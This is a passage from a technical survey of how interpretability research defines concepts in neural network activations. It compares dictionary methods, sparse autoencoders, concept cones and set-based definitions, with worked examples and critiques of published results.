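Another option is to require that the network use the direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues measure this by moving the activations along the write vector and recording how the class probabilities change, again comparing the results with those for random directions. This criterion can conflict with the requirement that units be understandable. With 448 directions in ResNet18, the detectors from their method had an average precision of 0.82 to 0.83, meaning that when a detector was active, its named concept was present about four times in five. Principal component analysis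 had an average precision of 0.25, but its components had more influence on the network's output, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 to 0.61 for the directions from their method. In the networks trained on ImageNet, the differences in influence were slight.

So which of these two methods finds concepts better in ResNet18 depends on which of the two criteria is used. The methods can be compared because both supply read and write vectors, but the definition of a virtual neuron does not specify which criterion to use.

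All these criteria apply to one unit at a time. A thousand slightly different directions for French could all meet them, and the units that meet them may leave part of the activation vector unexplained. To rule out such duplicates and gaps, a definition has to apply to the whole set of directions together, as it does when a concept is an element of a dictionary.

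## A concept as one element of a dictionary

If a concept is defined as an atom, or element, of a dictionary, a direction for French is a concept only if it belongs to a set of directions whose weighted sums reconstruct the activation vectors. Missing directions cause reconstruction error. Adding a near-copy of an existing atom barely reduces this error, so near-copies are wasteful when only a few atoms are allowed.

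### One objective, many constraints

As in matrix factorisation, the task is to approximate the matrix *A* of activation vectors by a product of codes *Z* and atoms *D*, which means minimising

‖*A* − *ZD*‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *A* and those of *ZD*.

Without further constraints, the error can be reduced to zero by setting *D* to the identity matrix and *Z* to *A*, but the "concepts" are then just the neurons. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main unsupervised methods for images all minimise this error and differ only in the constraint they add. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) took a further constraint from archetypal analysis, a statistical technique from 1994.

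| Method | Constraint | What an atom is |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, used in ACE | each code contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | the centre of a cluster |
| PCA | atoms have length 1 and are at right angles | a direction of large variance |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), used in the image method CRAFT | no negative entries in *Z* or *D* | a part that can be added but never subtracted |
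| Archetypal analysis | atoms lie in the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of real activation vectors | a real activation vector or a blend of several |
| SAE | a trained encoder computes the codes, with at most *K* non-zero entries | a vector that helps to rebuild some inputs and is absent from most |

Unsupervised concept extraction is often described as sparse coding, and this description mostly fits the methods in the table. K-means is the sparsest case, with one active atom per input. PCA fits the objective, but its codes aren't sparse because they normally contain no zeros. Methods that return a whole subspace for each concept need a looser version of the scheme. Probes and CAVs fall outside it because they start from labels and don't have to reconstruct anything.

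### The same activations, different concepts

To see how much the constraint matters, suppose a layer has two neurons and three photographs show a dog, a ball, and a dog with a ball. Their activation vectors, the rows of *A*, are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2).

With two atoms, NMF can rebuild *A* exactly in only one way, apart from the lengths of the atoms. Contributions can't cancel, so an atom that helps to build (2, 0) must have zero as its second entry, and an atom that helps to build (0, 2) must have zero as its first. The atoms are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1), with codes (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and the concepts are "dog" and "ball".

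PCA first finds the single direction that captures most of the data. Without the usual step of subtracting the mean, which here would change only the order of the atoms, this direction is (0.71, 0.71). The second atom, at right angles to the first, is (0.71, −0.71). The codes are (1.41, 1.41), (1.41, −1.41) and (2.83, 0). These atoms and codes also rebuild *A* exactly, but the concepts are now something like "how much is in the picture" and "dog rather than ball".

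K-means with three clusters also reconstructs the activations exactly. Each photograph becomes its own atom, and "dog with ball" is no more closely related to "dog" than to any other concept. Reconstruction error is zero for all three answers, so it can't be used to choose between them. On real activations, too, many dictionaries can fit about equally well.

Archetypal analysis would exclude both of PCA's atoms. It requires *D* = *WA*, where the rows of *W* have no negative entries and add up to 1, so every atom is a weighted average of real photographs. The entries of such an average add up to at least 2, so (0.71, 0.71) is too short, although the longer vector (1, 1) in the same direction would be allowed. No such average has a negative entry, which rules out (0.71, −0.71) at any length. The atoms (2, 0) and (0, 2) are allowed because they are photographs themselves. Fel, Lubana and colleagues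 build this constraint into an SAE, mainly so that repeated training runs produce more similar dictionaries. They also offer a version that improves reconstruction by allowing atoms slightly outside this set of averages.

For an ordinary SAE with room for three atoms, (0.71, 0.71) is a useful addition to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the atoms for "dog" and "ball". Reconstructing (2, 2) from "dog" and "ball" takes coefficients that sum to 4, while the new atom alone needs a coefficient of 2.83, so using it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The "dog" latent then does not activate on a photograph that contains a dog and a ball. A drawback of defining concepts jointly is therefore that an atom's meaning depends on the other atoms in the dictionary.

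### What the first comparison found

A common objective also allows common measurements. Fel and colleagues applied PCA, k-means and NMF to the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. They measured five things:

- the reconstruction error, relative to the size of the activations
- the share of coefficients that are zero
- how much the atoms change when the method runs on different subsets of the images
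- the distance between the distribution of real activations and that of the reconstructions
- how far a typical reconstruction lies from the nearest real activations.

The results for ResNet50 were as follows. Higher is better for the zeros and lower is better for everything else.

| | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of zeros | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
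| Change between subsets | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Some of these results follow from how the methods are defined. No other set of equally many directions can have a lower error than PCA's, and k-means has the most zeros. PCA can also miss a concept without any of these measurements showing it. If every picture of a dog shows the dog's head, the head contributes no variance within that class, so PCA may not give it an atom.

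Fel and colleagues recommended NMF as a compromise, partly because earlier studies with human participants had found its concepts easy to interpret. The choice is reasonable but depends on how one weighs the measurements. Across the three networks, NMF ranked first alone in one of fifteen comparisons and tied for first in three. It also requires non-negative activations, so it cannot be applied to a transformer's residual stream.

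For the SAE, this study showed only a set of example images for the class "rabbit". *Archetypal SAE* later compared SAEs with two variants of NMF that accept negative activations. On four large vision models, the SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, but their atoms varied more between training runs.

The five measurements don't test whether the network uses a concept. Fel and colleagues treat this as a separate step, because "grass" may help to reconstruct the activations for a picture of a St Bernard without helping the network to recognise the breed. The step is simple in the second-to-last layer, because a class score there is **a** · **v** plus a constant, where **v** contains the weights for that class. When **a** is replaced with its reconstruction, atom **d**ᵢ contributes exactly *z*ᵢ(**d**ᵢ · **v**) to the score. In earlier layers, the rest of the network is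 nonlinear, and different ways of scoring importance can give different results.

### Changing the encoder

Two SAEs with the same objective and the same number of active latents can still learn different atoms if their encoders differ. An ordinary encoder computes all its coefficients at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that this works reliably only when the atoms are nearly at right angles, and they replace the encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing. It starts with the whole activation vector (less a constant offset) and repeats three steps:

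1. Take the dot product of every atom with whatever remains of the vector, and pick the atom with the largest result.
2. Add that result to the atom's coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom, multiplied by the result, from the remainder.

The earlier example with French and formality shows the difference. Let the atoms be (1, 0) for French and (0.71, 0.71) for formality. A formal English text has the activation vector (1, 1). If each atom also serves as its own read vector, the readings are 1 for French and 1.41 for formality, so the French latent is active even though the text is English. Matching pursuit picks formality first and subtracts 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1). Nothing remains, so the coefficient for French stays at zero.

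Matching pursuit doesn't need separate read vectors. Once the algorithm has removed formality, the dot product of the French atom with the remainder equals (0.5, −0.5) · **a**, which is half the reading from the correct read vector (1, −1). In effect, the algorithm computes a new read vector at each step from the atoms it has already picked. An ordinary SAE could learn (1, −1) as an encoder row, but it must use the same row for every input. With more atoms than dimensions, no single row can exclude all the distractors.

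However, the algorithm is greedy. For a text with one unit each of French and formality, the activation vector is (2, 1), and the correct coefficients are 1 and 1.41. After two steps, the algorithm assigns 0.5 to French and 2.12 to formality, because it chose formality first and included part of French's contribution in that coefficient.

Costa and colleagues compared this SAE with four ordinary ones on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training directly on the images. This SAE reconstructed the images more accurately at every level of sparsity, with half as many parameters. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but the atoms selected for any one image overlapped less. The atoms selected first tended to look like whole digits, and the later ones like pen strokes. Three of the four ordinary SAEs learned mainly strokes, and the fourth learned mainly whole digits.

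A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested the idea on an artificial hierarchy of concepts. Concepts on the same level, comparable to two breeds of dog, had overlapping directions, while concepts on different levels were at right angles. Only the matching-pursuit SAE preserved both properties. The encoder is thus part of the definition, because it affects both which atoms training finds and how the SAE detects them.

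### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, extend the dictionary view to a supervised method, the concept bottleneck model. SAE coefficients are never negative, so every reconstruction is a sum of atoms with non-negative weights, apart from the constant offset. The set of all such sums is a cone:

cone(*D*) = {α₁**d**₁ + α₂**d**₂ + … , with every α ≥ 0}

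For the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cone is the wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. It contains (3, 1), which is 2(1, 0) + (1, 1), but not (0, 1) or (1, −1). K-means and NMF also produce cones. Rocchi and colleagues include PCA too, but its coefficients can be negative, so its atoms generate a whole subspace.

A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each named concept:

*ĉ*ᵢ = σ(**w**ᵢ · **a** + *b*ᵢ)

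The scores are also never negative, because σ is a sigmoid. Rocchi and colleagues treat the scores as codes and the weight vectors **w**ᵢ as atoms, so the bottleneck has its own cone.

They don't expect the two cones to coincide, because an SAE has to rebuild everything in the activations, whereas a bottleneck contains only the concepts that people put on the list. Their hypothesis is that a good SAE's cone contains the bottleneck's directions, and that each direction needs only a few atoms. To test it, they take each bottleneck direction **v** and look for non-negative weights that minimise

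‖**v** − (α₁**d**₁ + α₂**d**₂ + …)‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

They then compare the SAE with the bottleneck in five ways:

- Coverage is the total squared length of these approximations divided by the total squared length of the original directions. A value of 1 means that the SAE's cone contains every bottleneck direction.
- Geometric alignment takes each SAE atom, finds its highest correlation with any bottleneck direction, and averages over the atoms. It ignores the sign, so an atom that points the opposite way counts as a match, although the cone excludes it.
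- Activation alignment does the same with the codes, asking whether a latent and a bottleneck concept are active on the same images.
- *R*² is the share of the variance in the bottleneck's scores that a linear regression on the SAE's codes explains.
- F1 works image by image. It matches the 20 most active latents to bottleneck concepts and measures the overlap with the 20 concepts that have the highest scores.

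They also propose counting the atoms that each bottleneck direction needs, which would test the second half of the hypothesis. But their result tables give the sparsity of the SAE's codes instead.

The measures can disagree even in simple cases. The cone of two atoms slightly above and below the horizontal axis contains (1, 0), although neither atom points along that axis. Rocchi and colleagues also prove that *R*² can be 1 while activation alignment is close to zero. If each latent is the sum of 100 independent yes/no concepts plus a small extra amount of one of them, a regression can undo the mixing exactly, but each latent has a correlation of only about 0.1 with any single concept.

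### What the cone measurements found

The experiments used three image networks (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2), six kinds of SAE and two datasets. For CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the bottleneck had 168 attributes labelled by people. For ImageNet, it had 3,545 concepts labelled by a vision-language model.

Untrained SAEs, whose atoms are random, had higher coverage than trained ones in all six combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, coverage was 0.87 for the untrained SAE and 0.17 for the trained one. For DINOv2, it was 0.87 and 0.01. The trained SAEs did better on the other measures. For ResNet-50, the trained SAE had an *R*² of 0.71, compared with 0.32 for the untrained one.

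Rocchi and colleagues explain that random atoms are more spread out and therefore generate a larger cone. J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 that the cone of 2*d* random directions in *d* dimensions is the entire space with probability one half, and that with many more directions it almost always is. The SAEs in this comparison had 2*d* atoms, and a random dictionary of this size can hardly fail a containment test. The penalty on the weights probably kept its coverage below 1.

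The same problem complicates the results on dictionary size. These are for ImageNet, with the number of atoms given as a multiple of the layer's dimensions:

| | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Coverage, DINOv2 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Activation alignment, ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Activation alignment, DINOv2 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

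Rocchi and colleagues identify a "sweet spot" at about ×2 and say coverage levels off beyond it, but in their own numbers most of the increase comes after ×2. It is also unclear whether coverage increases because larger SAEs find more of the human concepts or only because more atoms make a wider cone.

Denser codes had a similar effect. With a ×4 dictionary for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, raising the share of active latents from 0.12 to 1.2 per cent increased coverage from 0.05 to 0.94, and raising it further to 10 per cent added almost nothing. Geometric alignment rose from 0.115 to 0.126, then fell to 0.093. For DINOv2, coverage rose from under 0.01 to 0.53 and then 0.92, while geometric alignment fell from 0.18 to 0.08 and then 0.07. F1 rose between the sparsest and densest settings in only one of the six combinations, and only slightly, although Rocchi and colleagues report that it improves.

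Some of the *R*² values on CUB are probably uninformative. With 8,192 latents for ResNet-50, *R*² was 1.00 at nearly every level of sparsity. CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, split about evenly between training and testing, and a regression with 8,192 predictors can fit almost any scores on 6,000 images. Even the random SAE reached 0.85 on CUB with half as many latents.

No kind of SAE was best in every comparison. For ResNet-50 on CUB, the standard SAE had a coverage of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for the archetypal SAE and 0.25 for one that keeps the *k* largest coefficients. But the archetypal SAE had the highest F1. The matching-pursuit SAE had an *R*² of 0.69, while all the others were above 0.95. Better reconstruction of handwritten digits evidently doesn't guarantee a better match with human concepts.

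### Read vectors in a cone of write vectors

The containment test is sensitive to the number of atoms, but its more basic problem is that it compares two different kinds of vectors. A bottleneck's weights are read vectors, because they are trained to predict whether a concept is present, whereas SAE atoms are write vectors. There is no general reason for a cone of write vectors to contain the read vectors for the same concepts.

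In the French example, an SAE with the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1) has found exactly what French and formality add to the activations. The correct read vectors are (1, −1) for French and (0, 1) for formality, and both lie outside the cone. The nearest points inside it are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). With no penalty on the weights, coverage is

(1 + 0.5) / (2 + 1) = 0.5

so a perfect dictionary gets half marks. Now take an SAE whose atoms are the read vectors themselves. Its coverage is 1. It can also rebuild every activation vector (*c* + *u*, *u*) without negative coefficients, as

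(*c* + *u*)(1, −1) + (*c* + 2*u*)(0, 1)

but neither coefficient measures French or formality. A sparsity penalty would count against this dictionary, because a purely French text needs both of its atoms and only one of the correct ones. The coverage score prefers it all the same.

This happens beyond the example because the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights, as *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out. With two atoms in a plane, the read vectors are inside the cone only if the atoms are at least 90 degrees apart. At exactly 90 degrees, the read and write vectors point the same way and the test is sound. The test goes wrong when atoms are less than 90 degrees apart, as those for related concepts often might be.

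Rocchi and colleagues do not discuss the difference between reading and writing. In their proof that bottlenecks have cones, they multiply each score by its read vector, add the results, and describe the sum as what the classifier receives. But they define the model so that the classifier receives the scores themselves, and nothing in training makes the sum resemble the activation vector.

The mismatch might explain part of the results for DINOv2 on ImageNet, where the trained SAE had a coverage of 0.01 but its codes predicted the bottleneck's scores with an *R*² of 0.77. A dictionary of correct write vectors could produce this combination, but so could a narrow cone that lacks many of the concepts, if the codes still carry the information in mixed form. The published measurements can't distinguish between these two explanations.

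The test would be easy to repair. One could convert the bottleneck's weights into write vectors with the covariance formula, or use a variant of the bottleneck, described by Rocchi and colleagues, that defines each concept by a difference of means. One could also leave the weights as they are and compare them with the SAE's encoder rows.

Their best reply is that they never rely on coverage alone. Activation alignment, *R*² and F1 avoid this problem because they compare how units respond to the same images and never compare a read vector with a write vector. But these measures compare the inputs on which each concept is active rather than the atoms, and one could apply them to two methods that have no dictionary.

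## A concept as the set of inputs it applies to

One can define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, which logicians call an extensional definition. The human concept "French" is then the set of all French texts, and an SAE latent's concept is the set of texts on which it is active. The latent matches the human concept to the extent that the two sets coincide. This definition also allows one to compare a probe for French with a latent, even when their vectors cannot sensibly be compared, because each is positive for some texts and not for others.

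Chenhao Zhang, Chris Lin and Su-In Lee apply this definition to SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They argue that a direction alone isn't a concept that people can interpret. For example, the read vector (1, −1) gives every text a number, but whether a reading of 0.4 counts as French depends on a threshold, and nobody could tell that the number relates to French without looking at some texts. Researchers already interpret a latent by collecting the inputs that activate it most and asking a person or a language model what those inputs have in common. Zhang and colleagues use sets of activation vectors rather than inputs. They justify this by a result that language models give different texts different activation vectors, so each set of texts corresponds to its own set of vectors.

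The definition is even more permissive than the virtual neuron, since any set of inputs counts as a concept, including a random one. Sutton and Cristianini (2020), in *On the Learnability of Concepts*, accept this and ask which sets a classifier can learn. They trained linear classifiers on half of a word list and tested whether the classifiers could pick out the other half from random words. For ten lists compiled by psychologists, on subjects such as family, anger and work, the classifiers were 88 to 94 per cent accurate with word vectors from the GloVe algorithm. For 1,000 random lists, the average accuracy was 50 per cent and the highest was 55. Accuracy on the psychologists' lists also fell to about 50 per cent when random numbers replaced the word vectors. Learnability therefore depends on both the set and the representation, and it gives a reason to single out some sets.

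### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang and colleagues let a concept correspond to one latent or to a group. A group is active only when all its latents are, so its set is the intersection of theirs. They distinguish three grades of success:

- Detection: the group is active on every input in the concept. This is easy, because a latent that is always active detects everything.
- Separation: the group is also inactive on every other input in the data.
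- Approximation: the group's region matches the concept throughout activation space, including places where the data has no inputs.

To see when each is possible, suppose that a layer has two neurons. The first has a negative activation for blue and a positive one for yellow, and the second has a negative activation for green and a positive one for red. Five colour patches have these activation vectors: yellow (2, 0), blue (−2, 0), red (0, 2), green (0, −2) and grey (0, 0).

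A ReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line. It can separate yellow by being active wherever the first number exceeds 1. It cannot separate grey, which is at (0, 0). Before the ReLU, the latent's value at grey is the average of its values at yellow and blue, so if it is inactive on both, it is inactive on grey too. The theorem generalises this argument using convex hulls. The hull of a set is the set of all weighted averages of its points. One latent can separate a concept exactly when the concept's hull does not touch the closed hull of everything else (the hull together with its boundary). Grey fails this condition because the hull of the four colours is a diamond with grey at its centre.

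Two latents can do it:

*z*₁ = ReLU(1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂)  
*z*₂ = ReLU(1 + *a*₁ + *a*₂)

The first is inactive on yellow and red, the second is inactive on blue and green, and both are active on grey. A group works as long as the concept's own hull contains none of the other points and does not come arbitrarily close to them. For each outside point, one can draw a line that separates it from the whole hull, and finitely many such lines are always enough.

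The concept "coloured", which contains the four outer patches, fails even this test because its hull includes grey, so no group of any size can separate it. This is partly because of how Zhang and colleagues define a group. A rule requiring *at least one* of four latents to be active, one for each colour, would pick out "coloured" exactly. They use such unions to describe feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a small one, but they don't count a union as having learned the broad concept.

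Separation also permits misclassifications away from the data. The two latents for grey are both active along a diagonal strip that includes (5, −5), so they would classify a vivid yellow-green patch as grey. Approximation rules this out. Adding two more latents, ReLU(1 − *a*₁ + *a*₂) and ReLU(1 + *a*₁ − *a*₂), restricts the strip to a small diamond around grey.

In general, groups of latents can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely if and only if the concept is convex, apart from exceptions with probability zero. A convex concept contains every point between any two of its members. The number of latents needed can be enormous. For a smooth, curved concept in *r* dimensions, the error bound for *m* latents shrinks in proportion to *m* to the power −2/(*r* − 1). Halving the bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions, but 2⁵⁰ times as many (about a thousand trillion) in 101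 dimensions.

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether real concepts are convex. They found approximate convexity throughout networks for images, audio, text, human activity and medical images, and fine-tuning generally increased it. This is more encouraging for groups of latents than for single latents, since a concept like grey can be convex without a single latent capturing it.

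The geometric results apply to SAEs whose latents switch on independently of each other. In a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the *k* largest values, the set of inputs that activate a latent can have holes. With *k* = 2 and three latents whose values at a point *x* on a line are 1, 2 + *x* and 2 − *x*, the first latent is active at *x* = −2 and *x* = 2, but not at *x* = 0, where the other two have larger values.

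### How many concepts a dictionary can hold

If each concept must have a group of its own with at most *k* latents, the number of concepts cannot exceed the number of such groups. With 1,000 latents and *k* = 1, the limit is 1,000. With *k* = 2, it is

1,000 + (1,000 × 999) / 2 = 500,500

and with *k* = 3 it is about 167 million. The count explains how a dictionary could cover far more concepts than it has latents, but it doesn't show that any dictionary does so. Many pairs of latents may never be active together, and the sets that the others pick out need not correspond to anything people recognise.

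### From inputs to latents and back

Finding tigers in an SAE means starting from a set of inputs and looking for latents, while interpreting a latent means starting from the latent and looking for inputs. Zhang and colleagues connect the two tasks through formal concept analysis, a theory that Bernhard Ganter and Rudolf Wille developed for tables of objects and attributes. In their table, Zhang and colleagues use inputs as the objects and latents as the attributes, and a cross means that the latent is active on that input.

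| Input | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger in a forest | × | × | |
| Tiger in snow | × | × | × |
| Lion | × | | |
| Zebra | | × | |

The map *f* takes a set of inputs to the latents that are active on all of them, and *g* takes a set of latents to the inputs on which all of them are active. For the two tigers, *f* gives {A, B}, and applying *g* to {A, B} gives back the two tigers. For the lion, *f* gives {A}, but applying *g* to {A} gives the lion and both tigers, so no set of these latents is active only on lions.

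A formal concept is a pair of sets that lead to each other in this way. In the table it is a block of crosses that one cannot enlarge, if necessary after reordering the rows and columns, as *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (2026) explains. This table has five:

| Inputs | Latents | Possible description |
|---|---|---|
| all four | none | animal |
| both tigers, lion | A | big cat |
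| both tigers, zebra | B | striped animal |
| both tigers | A, B | tiger |
| tiger in snow | A, B, C | tiger in snow |

Adding inputs to a set can only shrink the set of latents active on all of them, or leave it unchanged. The maps *f* and *g* form a Galois connection, so a set of inputs *S* lies inside *g*(*M*) exactly when the set of latents *M* lies inside *f*(*S*). Both conditions mean that every latent in *M* is active on every input in *S*. The formal concepts form a lattice, an ordering from general to specific in which "tiger" lies below both "big cat" and "striped animal".

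The table also shows why the two tasks can give different answers. Suppose that a researcher wants the single latent that best detects tigers and scores each one by

F1 = 2 × (inputs in both sets) / (inputs in the first set + inputs in the second)

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Latents A and B each score 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8, and C scores 0.67. So A is as good a tiger detector as any latent here. But the best label for A is "big cat", with a score of 1. Both answers are correct, and someone who reports A as "the tiger latent" has answered only the first question. The disagreement vanishes if the researcher may choose the pair {A, B}.

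One can also build a lattice from human attributes instead of latents. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes apply. Experiments on parts of WordNet, a database of word meanings, supported the idea that language models' embeddings contain such lattices.

### What trained SAEs achieve

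A theorem about which sets latents *could* pick out doesn't guarantee that training will find those latents. Zhang and colleagues first tested this in the plane, with clusters of points as the human concepts. A single latent separated an easy cluster perfectly. For harder clusters, groups did much better than single latents (F1 for the best of ten training runs, with SAEs of 16 latents):

| Concept and task | SAE | One latent | Best group |
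|---|---|---|---|
| No single latent can separate it, but a group can | ReLU | 0.41 | 0.85 (4 latents) |
| | Top-K | 0.46 | 0.96 (3 latents) |
| Overlaps one other concept; approximation | ReLU | 0.71 | 0.93 (4 latents) |
| | Top-K | 0.78 | 0.91 (5 latents) |
| Overlaps three others; approximation | ReLU | 0.28 | 0.63 (5 latents) |

A larger group can match the concept less well, because each extra latent can exclude some of the inputs the concept applies to. Adding a fifth latent to the best group of four in the first row reduced F1 from 0.85 to 0.09.

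They also measured how often the two tasks disagree, by finding the best group for a concept and then the best concept for that group. For clusters that did not overlap, the two concepts differed in 44 to 72 per cent of cases in the smallest SAEs and in at most 5 per cent in the largest. For overlapping clusters, they still differed in 20 to 31 per cent of cases in the largest SAEs. Most human concepts overlap, so the result for overlapping clusters is probably the better guide to practice.

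The next test used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with activations from the vision model DINOv3. A linear classifier trained with labels reached an F1 of 0.998 on its training images, so these classes nearly meet the condition for a single latent. Yet the best groups reached only 0.90 in Top-K SAEs and 0.75 in ReLU SAEs. Unlike the classifier, an SAE is trained without labels, and its objectives of reconstruction and sparsity don't reward placing a boundary where a human concept ends.

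On sentences from Yelp reviews, the best groups of latents misclassified 17 per cent of inputs, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for Imagenette. In both datasets, the effect of group size on F1 depended on sparsity. In the sparsest SAEs, F1 tended to fall as soon as the group included a second latent, whereas in denser ones it more often rose.

Groups of latents can also pick out concepts that were absent from the SAE's training data. When the training images included tench, a kind of fish, a single Top-K latent detected the class with an F1 of 0.98. When Zhang and colleagues left tench out, the best group of latents still reached 0.80. In the ReLU SAE, 94 per cent of the images that the group selected were tench, but the group missed 39 per cent of the tench images. An SAE can therefore represent much of a concept without having a latent for it.

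### Letters in a language model

The hardest test of the lattice used a language model. Zhang and colleagues took 168,964 tokens (words and word fragments) from the vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B and treated each of the 26 possible first letters as a human concept. A probe on the model's activations identified the first letter with 96 per cent accuracy, so the activations did contain that information. They then examined 36 SAEs.

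Classical formal concept analysis fails on SAE latents because hardly any latent is active on every token of a concept. If a latent only has to be active on 70 per cent of a letter's tokens, each qualifying latent misses different tokens, so the intersection of all of them leaves out many of the letter's tokens. This happened for 99 per cent of letters in ReLU SAEs and 84 per cent in Top-K SAEs. Zhang and colleagues therefore considered the latents that covered at least 70 per cent of a letter's tokens and represented the letter by the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

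That latent rarely matched the letter. In 5 per cent of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter, it covered the letter and at least 70 per cent of the tokens it was active on started with that letter. In 55 per cent, it covered nearly the whole letter but was active on far more tokens, typically 2.7 times as many as the letter has. The latent for *b*, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so its concept seems closer to "*b* near the start". Going from a letter to its latent, and then to the smallest human concept that covered the latent, led back to the same letter in 6 per cent of cases.

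In feature absorption, a latent for "starts with *s*" fails on some *s* words because another latent is active in its place. Comparing sets also showed that the second latent is not a special case of the first, contrary to the usual account. The set for a special case would lie almost entirely inside the first latent's set, and none of the 7,067 absorbing latents met this condition. One of them, active on tokens such as "stasis", was also active on "RestController" because it responded to "st" anywhere in a token, so its set only partly overlapped with the set for "starts with *s*".

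### Membership in degrees

Yes/no membership suits a concept like a word's first letter better than "formal" or "red", which can apply to different degrees. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) allows fuzzy concepts, which give every point a degree of membership. An ordinary set is the special case where every degree is 0 or 1. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ge Yan, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng similarly define a concept as a function from inputs to [0, 1] whose value is the probability that the concept is present. Human labels give values of 0 or 1, and a model that compares images with text can give values in between.

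The definition turns the labelling of a neuron into a statistical problem. The researcher has a list of candidate concepts and a sample of inputs, and picks the concept whose values agree best with the neuron's. The danger is that the winner agrees with the neuron only on this sample. Yan and colleagues prove a limit on how far that can mislead. If the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ

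true score of the chosen label ≥ best true score on the list − 2√(log(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*)

where *N* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of independently drawn inputs. The square root is the largest error one should expect in the measured score of any candidate. It appears twice because the sample may overrate the chosen label and underrate the best one.

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the chosen label is within 0.046 of the best. With 100 images the margin is 0.46, which is almost no guarantee. Increasing the number of candidates has little effect, since 20,000 candidates with 10,000 images raise the margin only to 0.052. Rare concepts require more images under other scores. Recall, for example, is the share of a concept's examples on which the neuron is active, so only those examples count towards *n*. If a concept is present in one image in a thousand, 10,000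 images contain only about ten examples.

Yan and colleagues call this a guarantee of faithfulness, but the theorem guarantees only that the chosen label is nearly as good as the best candidate on the list, even if no candidate describes the neuron. The guarantee also has the weaknesses of the score. For example, a label that never applies is 95 per cent accurate for a neuron that is active on 5 per cent of images.

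Their second guarantee concerns a set of labels. They draw 100 new samples with replacement from the original one, label the neuron on each, and keep the most frequent labels until these account for 95 of the 100 results. The theorem gives a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, provided that this label is one of the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin. When the score is accuracy and there are 1,000 candidates and 10,000 images, a margin of 0.05 keeps the chance of a wrong label below 1 per cent in each trial, but at a margin of 0.03 the bound on that chance exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The proof also treats the 100 samples as independent, but they all come from the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, every trial could give the wrong label.

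In practice, labels are only moderately stable. Yan and colleagues tested two labelling methods, NetDissect, which uses images with labelled regions, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses the image–text model CLIP. In ResNet-50, a neuron's most frequent label came up in 79 per cent of trials with NetDissect and 67 per cent with CLIP-Dissect. In another image classifier, ConvNeXt, the figures were 28 and 54 per cent. CLIP-Dissect also labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on the number of images used, which ranged from 100 to 50,000.

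### What a set of inputs leaves out

Under this definition, two concepts that apply to the same inputs are one concept. If all the French texts in a dataset are legal documents and all the legal documents are French, comparing sets cannot show whether a latent represents the language or the genre. A more varied dataset would separate these two concepts, but not philosophers' standard example, animals with a heart and animals with kidneys, because every animal with one has the other. Approximation also covers activation vectors outside the data, but somebody would then have to decide whether a concept applies to vectors that no real input has produced. Barez and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information recognisable in different contexts. Two such units could have the same examples, but the definition gives no procedure for telling them apart.

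A unit's concept also changes with the dataset. If someone adds a tabby cat to the table of animals and latents A and B are both active on it, no group picks out tigers as a whole any more, even though the network has not changed. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the language model BERT suggested a different meaning in each of three datasets. The paper therefore distinguishes concept directions that hold within one dataset from those that hold globally.

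*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* accepts the need to check an explanation on several datasets, but attributes part of the illusion to looking only at the inputs with the highest activations. This seems right, because the top few sentences are a small and unusual part of the set on which a neuron is active, and a label that fits them may fit little else. But even the complete set is drawn from a particular collection of inputs. Comparing two methods for finding a concept therefore requires using the same inputs for both, as well as a threshold for each unit, and the result holds for that collection.

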